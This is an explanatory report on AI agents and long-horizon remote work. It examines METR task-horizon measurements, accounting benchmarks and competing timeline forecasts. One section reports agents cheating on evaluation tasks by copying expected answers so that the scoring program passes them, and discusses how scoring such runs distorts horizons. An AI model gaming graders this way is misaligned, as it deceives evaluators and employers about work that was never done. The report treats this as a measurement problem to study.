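# Will scaling and reinforcement learning produce AI agents that can do remote work over days and weeks?

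## The question and the two sides

Remote work is paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer. AI agents, which are language models running in a loop with tools such as a browser or a code editor, already finish some software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue one goal coherently through many dependent steps, over work that would take a person days or weeks. Some researchers expect agents to have this ability in every remote job within a few years. Others expect it to take a decade or several decades.

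Bookkeeping for a small firm shows what remote work over weeks involves. Over a month, the bookkeeper posts invoices, matches the bank's records to the ledger, estimates expenses that haven't been billed yet, and closes the books. Each task is short, and the hard part is connecting them. In week four, she has to remember that the landlord refunded a deposit in week one. If a balance is off by $400, she has to notice and find the bad entry instead of posting a correction on top of it. She has to ask the owner about payments she can't explain. If he says one belonged to his other company, she has to replan and redo part of the month's work.

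Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, tested something close to this in 2025 by giving leading models a year of financial data from a real software company and having them close the books each month. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Over the following months, the balances drifted more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before working out what the source data meant, struggled to repair the entries, and then gave up.

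Those models are now old. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones in *APEX-Accounting* on 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies, grading each task on about 14 pass-or-fail criteria. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts, and on 58% of the tasks, no model got everything right in any attempt. These figures probably understate how well agents do on average bookkeeping, because the team chose tasks on which three strong models had scored low. In other ways the test is easier than the job. Every task starts from a company's files at one month-end, so mistakes never carry over into the next month. The team also left out tasks that need a human in the loop, so the test doesn't measure whether agents know when to ask a question, a skill the team says real staff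 accountants "exercise constantly".

### How agents work

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict text and other data at very large scale. This gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no practice at completing tasks. It gets that practice from reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. RL is easiest on verifiable tasks, where a program can check success quickly. The usual example is writing code that must pass a set of tests.

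Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after pretraining and RL, and more of it lets the model work longer on a task. How much this helps depends on the model. In tests by Benchek and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria when spending was capped at $1 per task and 55.2% when the cap was $50. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% at the $1 cap and gained less than five percentage points over the same range.

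To turn a model into an agent, developers surround it with software that carries out its requests. For example, the model requests a file, the software returns its contents, and the model makes its next request. The run ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. In one run, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a law firm had booked certain client costs correctly. Over 19 turns it listed the files, read the ledger workbook, filtered the general ledger and ran a short program over the entries, but it never opened the document that settled the question. It reported that the two balances agreed, at zero. They did agree, but they were zero because the firm had wrongly booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense instead of as an advance to the client.

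### The argument for short timelines

The case for expecting agents that can do weeks of remote work within a few years has four premises.

1. Task horizons measure agency. A task horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.
2. Task horizons grow at least exponentially, so that each doubling takes no longer than the one before.
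3. More pretraining and more RL will sustain this growth.
4. Success on software carries over to other remote work.

If all four hold, AI agents would go from eight-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (160 hours) in about a year and a half. That increase takes a little over four doublings, and Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, put the doubling time at about four and a half months.

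Premise 1 depends on measurements by METR, an organisation that times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. It therefore matters how closely those tasks resemble real work. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves listed several gaps, including very large codebases, interacting projects, and work where nobody supplies tests or other feedback. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) argue in *CEO-Bench* that agents are becoming proficient at isolated short tasks, but that their ability to handle long periods of uncertainty remains largely untested.

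The forecasters who rely most on task horizons have recently become wary of them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treated METR's task-horizon series as the best benchmark available for extrapolation. By the summer of 2026, the group saw "huge weaknesses" in the method, because it is unclear which horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. It now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and some to revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters guessed many of the inputs and say they may have leaned towards their existing views.

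The evidence on premise 2 is the record of time horizons since 2019 and a comparison with people. For a person, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, so later doublings might come more easily. Lifland and Jurkovic concede that this may not hold for AI, because models have so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

The evidence on premise 3 is what developers have gained from each increase in computation and whether they can find enough long tasks to train on. The AI Futures Project expects that limits on chip production, investment and energy could slow the trend, and that AI's own contribution to AI research could speed it up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, is generally unconvinced by claims that the current approach has stopped producing progress. But he finds it plausible that models are limited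 by how little they learn on the job after training and by needing far more data than people do.

Tests on work outside software, such as freelance projects, tasks inside companies and accounting, can check premise 4 more directly than the other premises. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets. Among the stronger agents, 85% of failed attempts came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgement, and only 13% from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. One kind of misreading was to pay staff a full month's salary twice a month. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors, but they did not misread instructions less often. This is some evidence against premise 4, because building errors seem to be the kind that automatic tests catch.

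The forecasters also have an argument that does not need premise 4, because it does not require software skill to carry over directly. They argue that if AI automates coding at an AI company, research there will speed up and produce systems that can do everything else. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, rejects this argument because he thinks a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote jobs, and because research also needs experiments and real-world data, which extra thinking cannot replace.

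### Who holds which view

Kokotajlo was the lead author of AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding at a leading company in 2027 and then speeds up its own development. Co-author Eli Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be, and that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It was not a joint prediction, though readers often take it as one. At publication, Lifland's own median for the scenario's coding milestone was 2030, and fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028. The group's forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in the summer the project judged that events were moving at 70 to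 90% of the scenario's pace.

The best-known case for slower progress comes from Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. His median estimate is about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He points out that most people would find this timeline aggressive. It is slow by the standards of the AI field, and Erdil wrote that even many of his colleagues at Epoch expected faster progress, so his forecast does not represent a shared Epoch view.

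Erdil has since left Epoch. In April 2025, he, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Barnett had already left Epoch, and Fortune reported that Besiroglu and Erdil would follow in about a month. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which agents learn office jobs through RL, and The Decoder reported that it was starting with software development.

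Someone who expects automation to take decades can reasonably start a company to bring it about. The founders wrote that current models "can't execute long-term plans without going off the rails", and they intend to supply the training that would fix this. But they have a commercial interest in concluding that such training is what agents lack.

### Erdil against Barnett

The founders of Mechanize do not agree on timelines either. In the first half of 2025, Erdil and Barnett debated them on Epoch AI's podcast, focusing mostly on when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for several years running. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil also estimated that an AI that could do any job a person could in principle do remotely was maybe 30 years away, down from his estimate of 40 in late 2023. His April 2025 essay gives 20 years for nearly the same milestone,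 which suggests that all these estimates are very rough.

Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't revise his timeline all the way now, if every revision made it shorter. Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to suspect a bias. The revenue of AI companies, which had exceeded his predictions, had influenced him most. Progress in mathematics influenced him much less, since very few people do mathematics for a living.

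Erdil cared more about agency, and here he relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what evolution made easy for humans is often hard for machines, and the reverse. His version looks at how much people differ in a skill. Computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold gain in computing and software to go from a club player's level at chess to a world champion's. A gap that wide suggests that evolution never tuned humans for chess. People differ far less in how well they carry out a simple plan and adapt it when something goes wrong, which suggests that evolution tuned humans heavily for this skill and that it will be hard for machines to match. Erdil illustrated this with Claude playing a Pokémon game. Its training data included so many walkthroughs that it could have advised a stuck player, yet it took some 72 hours to get out of one cave. He granted that the rule has exceptions.

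Barnett had seen similar failures, such as a browser-using agent returning to the same page over and over, but he disagreed about what they predict. He argued that AI had mastered game playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematics in the mid-2020s, so if only three or four such domains remain, 10 to 15 years should be enough. Erdil replied that those successes came with a billionfold increase in computation, and that no comparable increase is available for the next few domains. He added that someone in 2010 could equally have said that only one or two things were missing. He expected AI to master another capability as large as mathematics before 2030, but guessed that it would not be agency.

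Barnett thought the main bottleneck was coherence over time. Most jobs are ongoing and depend on background that a worker picks up over months, so a model that could keep track of it all would be far more useful. Erdil agreed, and thought this could be worth trillions of dollars a year. But he considered agency a separate problem, because models also failed at tasks that need hardly any memory. In one puzzle, one of 16 files holds a password, opening a file costs a dollar, and if a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too, but reasoning models opened files at random.

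These are anecdotes about models from early 2025, and Barnett fairly replied that people keep proposing such tests and models keep passing them soon afterwards. Erdil's statement of what would change his mind is more useful. He would need to see either a clear and rapid trend on a benchmark of agency that he could trust, or models becoming competent at games for which they have no walkthrough. METR's task horizons show such a trend, but whether they can be trusted is the same question as premise 1.

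### Four milestones

Part of the disagreement disappears once one asks what each forecast is about.

| Milestone | What it requires | Published median |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | On 5% of its computing power, an AI company can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer | 2030 (Lifland, in Lifland and Jurkovic) |
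| Automated coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, in an update by the AI Futures Project) |
| Full automation of remote work | AI can do every job that a person can do through a computer | About 2045 (Erdil) |
| Adoption | Employers actually hand the jobs over | None of these forecasts gives one |

The superhuman coder and the somewhat weaker automated coder both concern coding at an AI company. Neither implies that AI can keep a small firm's books. A superhuman coder need not even do all of a researcher's job, since the definition includes running experiments but not choosing them. Lifland's 2030 and Erdil's 2045 could therefore both be right, because they are dates for different milestones. The real dispute between the two sides is how long it will take to get from the first milestone to the second.

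Adoption is a separate question. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes any slowdown by governments. Erdil extrapolates from what customers pay for AI, so his date already reflects some adoption. Employers can also adopt AI long before it can replace anybody. Public Accountant describes a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner on average, took on more clients, and moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to talking with clients and checking the work.

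## What a task horizon measures

Premise 1 of the argument for short timelines is that task horizons measure agency. METR's researchers proposed the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret. A model that scores 70% on a coding test may or may not be useful to a programmer. A task horizon instead expresses a model's ability as an amount of skilled human work. Hours are easier to relate to a job than percentages, but only if the reader knows whose hours they are and how METR arrives at them.

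### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest only require looking up a fact, and the longest take a person up to about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

A long task has to be a single piece of work. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The bookkeeper's search for a wrong balance is similar, but it takes a month instead of hours.

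Next, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours instead of two and a half. Two Berkeley statisticians re-analysed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). They report that METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

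METR then turns the model into an agent, uses a small set of practice tasks to adjust the surrounding software, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. The agent works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on how much text it may process. Each run counts as a success or a failure.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It assumes that the agent's odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

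ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the chance that the agent succeeds, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. At a given β, a more capable agent has a higher α. With a larger β, the odds fall more with each doubling of human time. The chance p follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. METR gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that one kind of task doesn't dominate the fit.

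The 50% horizon is the human time at which p is 0.5. The left side of the equation is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.386, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β) minutes.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent attempts 30 tasks once each. Ten take a person 15 minutes, ten take an hour and ten take four hours. The agent completes eight of the 15-minute tasks, five of the one-hour tasks and two of the four-hour tasks. The best-fitting curve has α = 4.094 and β = 0.693, and it passes through all three success rates. The 50% horizon is 2^(4.094/0.693), or 60 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. So an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour can complete some four-hour tasks and fail some 15-minute ones.

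The curve is chosen for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time increases. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The paper treats such horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as measurements of how a model's reasoning breaks down, because they depend on who sets the human times and which tasks are included.

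### What a horizon does not tell you

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, explains the figure. The hours measure how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. An agent can also run for days on easy work, such as searching millions of documents for one fact, without having a long horizon.

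An agent with a 50% horizon of a given length can be much more likely to succeed on some tasks of that length than on others. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. Of the sets of repeated runs on a task, 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks, and an employer whose agent fails a task often won't gain by having it try again.

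The horizon is also weak evidence of how AI would perform in jobs outside the suite. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over jobs with eight-hour workdays. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to further differences that METR had listed. METR's tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require rationing a limited resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found that human time correlated only weakly with AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in April 2026 on a broad range of labour-market tasks. The analysis also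 fails on freelance projects.

A rising horizon is evidence of growing agency on self-contained software tasks, but it also reflects growth in knowledge and skill. In announcing its 2025 paper, METR argued that the horizon measures agency because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. The time a person needed for a task also predicted success well. Models at the time succeeded on almost all tasks that took a person less than four minutes, and on fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. But a task can also take a person a long time because it requires a lot of reading, or knowledge that few people have. A model that reads quickly and knows a great deal can therefore gain a longer horizon without getting much better at keeping to a plan.

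### Whose hours count

METR says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert takes, because the people it pays start with no background. A contractor who has never seen a piece of software must first learn where everything is and why it was built that way, which the programmer who maintains it already knows. METR includes this learning in the measured time. It therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

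This lengthens short tasks the most proportionally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a contractor needs 30 minutes to get to know a codebase. A repair that takes the maintainer five minutes takes the contractor 35, seven times as long. A change that takes the maintainer five hours takes the contractor five and a half, only a tenth longer. The second job is 60 times as long as the first for the maintainer, but only about nine times as long for the contractor.

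The choice of clock therefore also affects the doubling time. If models took 18 months to get from the easy repair to the hard change, their horizon would have doubled about every three months on the maintainer's clock and about every five and a half months on the contractor's. When METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, it found that the horizon doubled in under three months, compared with about seven months on its own tasks. METR suspects that at least part of the difference arises because the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified leave out the time needed to get to know the code.

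For a company that might hire a freelancer for a one-off remote job, the contractor's time is the relevant comparison. But most employees have been in their jobs for months or years, so an agent that replaces them has to match the maintainer's time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmer whose time METR uses. At that extreme, an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do tasks that would take such an expert about an hour and a half.

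### The record up to Claude Mythos Preview

METR has changed its task suite since 2025, so a model's figure can differ between versions. With the original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, the doubling time was around seven months over the six years to March 2025. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) added tasks, moved to new testing software and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been far behind the leading models at release. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. With the new suite, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole series, 131 days counting only models since 2023, and 89 days counting only models since 2024.

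On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the task horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Most of the 50% values below come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's chart a month after the correction. The older 80% values are from the original suite and were posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam.

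| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min (original suite) | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (original suite), about 3 hours (1.1) | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (original suite; 95% interval 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | – |
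| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (interval 5 to 66 hours) | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

The 80% column is more useful than the 50% column for anyone who plans to give an agent work without checking it, though an agent still fails one in five tasks at that horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same.

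The intervals matter more for recent models. By the central estimates, the horizon rose from three hours with GPT-5 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in six months, doubling every three months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were five hours, the doubling time would be about eight months, and if it were 66 hours, under six weeks. Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be real or a statistical artefact.

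The interval is so wide because the suite had too few hard tasks. To locate the task length at which an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remained that could put an upper limit on its horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

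*WeirdML Time Horizons* used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, to estimate horizons of 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, which are six times and three times METR's values. The length of a horizon therefore depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. The growth rate was roughly similar to METR's, with a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8).

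### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a suite with longer tasks in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. One of the eleven contributors, Nikola Jurkovic, also co-wrote *Timelines Forecast*, so a forecaster who relies on task horizons has helped to produce them. This is a reason to value outside checks, which METR makes possible for the earlier suites by publishing its analysis code and data.

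The new tasks should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the leading models on the new chart have reached a horizon of about one human working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The chart covers recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that rate of doubling, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR found in 2025.

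Naam reports a similar estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. Todd derived it from Anthropic's capabilities index for its own models. This is weak confirmation at best, because converting index points into hours requires calibration against earlier horizons.

The 3.6-month figure is a little shorter than the four months or so that people usually quoted for the earlier chart, but the difference is too small to show a new acceleration, since the WeirdML interval alone spans two months. The more useful result is that the trend did not visibly break when METR added longer tasks. For software, this weakens the objection that the trend rested on tasks of a few hours and would stop at anything closer to a real project.

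### How the human times could be wrong

A suite of week-long tasks is expensive to calibrate. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, a full working month, and some would fail and give no completion time. Newsroom America describes the human times for the longest tasks as estimates. METR already relied on experts' estimates for 29% of the tasks in the previous suite. Measured human times are therefore hardest to get at the top of the scale, where the newest models are.

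Errors in these times affect the estimated horizons more than the doubling time. A LessWrong user, ErnestScribbler (2026), tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or from a guess. When ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, the margins of error on the horizons widened by 14%. Assuming a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

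METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, and this choice understates what models can do. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, but METR averages only the times of people who finished. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

This partly answers Witkin's complaint that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. If they were all slower or faster than typical professionals, every horizon would be off by the same factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. METR calculated in 2025 that a tenfold error in the horizons would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about two years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same error would shift it by about one year.

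But the reassurance holds only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which he could not test without more data from METR. Their times would make hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true horizon would then have grown faster than METR's estimate. The opposite bias is just as possible for the newest tasks. If experts overestimate how long a week-long project takes, the latest horizon estimates are too long and the estimated doubling time is too short.

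### Scoring runs in which the agent cheats

An agent sometimes gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answers and copying them into its program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs. Several people then review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score.

How cheating runs are counted can change the horizon a lot. Suppose that three of the invented agent's 30 runs, all among its eight failures on four-hour tasks, were ones where it cheated and the scoring program passed it. Its horizon is 60 minutes if those runs count as failures, about 70 minutes if they are left out, and about two and a half hours if they count as successes.

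METR measured a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a bigger gap than all the measured progress from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, which was a factor of 18. Scoring matters this much because few tasks are long enough to test such a model, so a handful of runs determines where the curve crosses 50%.

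An employer would count a run with cheating as a failure, because the work hasn't been done. Counting it that way can understate the model's capability, since an agent that cheats might have been able to complete the task honestly. It is reasonable to measure either the work an agent completes or the work it is capable of, but a trend line that mixes the two would be meaningless.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

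METR's equation assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models.

Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of who answered which question correctly. Here the AI models were the students and the tasks were the questions. Nguyen and Fithian also replaced the straight-line relation between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time it takes humans with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data as long as longer tasks never became easier on average.

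The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI model than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Reading time may partly explain the flat stretch, since a person can spend 20 minutes working out unfamiliar code that a model takes in at once.

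Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend merely fit noise in the data. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their models on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of their statistical models did better than METR-style straight-line fits on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement was mostly in AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original margins of error. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes the horizons of recent models.

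Alongside new horizons, Nguyen and Fithian calculated each model's ability on the exam-style scale. Once rescaled, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than the new horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good measure of ability, but with somewhat wrong labels in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and a straight line through METR's points still describes steady progress. But with the same steady progress, a correctly measured horizon would rise very quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and more slowly after that. The leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 and o1, so a doubling time fitted to correctly measured horizons would depend on how much of that period the data included.

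There is no special reason to treat the ability scale as the true one either. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that no measure of AI has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer, each of which marks the same increase in temperature. As the same models improve, benchmark scores, horizons and indices can rise at different rates. If he is right, "exponential progress" describes a particular measure, and anyone who claims that AI is speeding up has to specify which measure they mean.

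Forecasts of work over weeks depend on how difficulty changes with task length beyond about 30 hours, which is uncertain because the data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed end there. They see no reason to assume that the relation stays straight beyond that point. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, a small gain in ability could take the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply instead, for example because early mistakes affect all later work, models could keep improving at the same pace while the horizon barely moved. METR's standard equation cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes a straight line.

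## Exponential and superexponential growth

Premise 2 of the argument for short timelines is that task horizons grow at least exponentially. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while in superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. The two look nearly the same for a year or two and then diverge quickly, so forecasters have to choose between them before there is enough data to tell them apart. The forecast behind AI 2027 gave them almost equal odds.

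### The horizon model behind AI 2027

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic tried to estimate when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend. It starts in March 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The doubling time is a compromise between METR's results of seven months for 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified.

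The forecasters' median estimate was that a superhuman coder needs a six-month horizon on real work at an AI company, measured by how long the best people take. Lifland put the requirement on METR's suite at ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks are tidier and the same horizon on them shows less ability. Jurkovic put it at a month and a half, with an interval from 16 hours to two working years.

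Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth slower than exponential. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the slower-than-exponential case, each takes 10% more.

A working year is 2,000 hours, so a ten-year horizon is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon. Reaching it takes 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's horizon of a month and a half is about 240 hours and takes 9.9 doublings. The table gives the months needed from March 2025, before the model's other adjustments.

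| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 29 months | 45 months | 71 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |

Lifland's requirement is 83 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference delays the superhuman coder by eight months if doublings get shorter, and by more than two years if they stay constant. The choice of curve therefore also determines how much the requirement, the other big guess in the model, matters.

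The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI begins to help with research. Lifland and Jurkovic each ran the model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges, and both got a median of 2027. For Lifland, that is earlier than even the date in the superexponential column, which suggests that the assumed help from AI had a large effect.

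Their other model starts from the date when agents reach a top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people have worked on for up to eight hours. It then adds time for seven gaps between those tasks and real work at an AI company. Lifland's median estimate for the gap in task length was 18 months at the 2024 pace of progress. He added about seven months for cost and speed, six for working without supplied tests, and three for very large codebases. The largest gap, task length, depends on the horizon and its doubling time, so this forecast also depends on whether the horizon grows exponentially or superexponentially.

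### Why the superexponential curve becomes infinite

Call the first doubling time d. The next doubling takes 0.9d, the one after that 0.81d, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

T = d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10d. With d at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Solving for the horizon H after t months, with H₀ as the starting horizon, gives:

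H = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

This is easier to see from the doubling time, which starts at 4.5 months and falls by a tenth of a month, or about three days, each month. It therefore reaches zero after 45 months.

The starting horizon H₀ multiplies the result but does not change the 45 months. A computational physicist who went through the forecasters' code in 2025 made this one of his main objections. He pointed out that, with these settings, the superhuman coder would arrive before the end of the decade even if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon a trillion years. A Reddit user had run a similar test on the full simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

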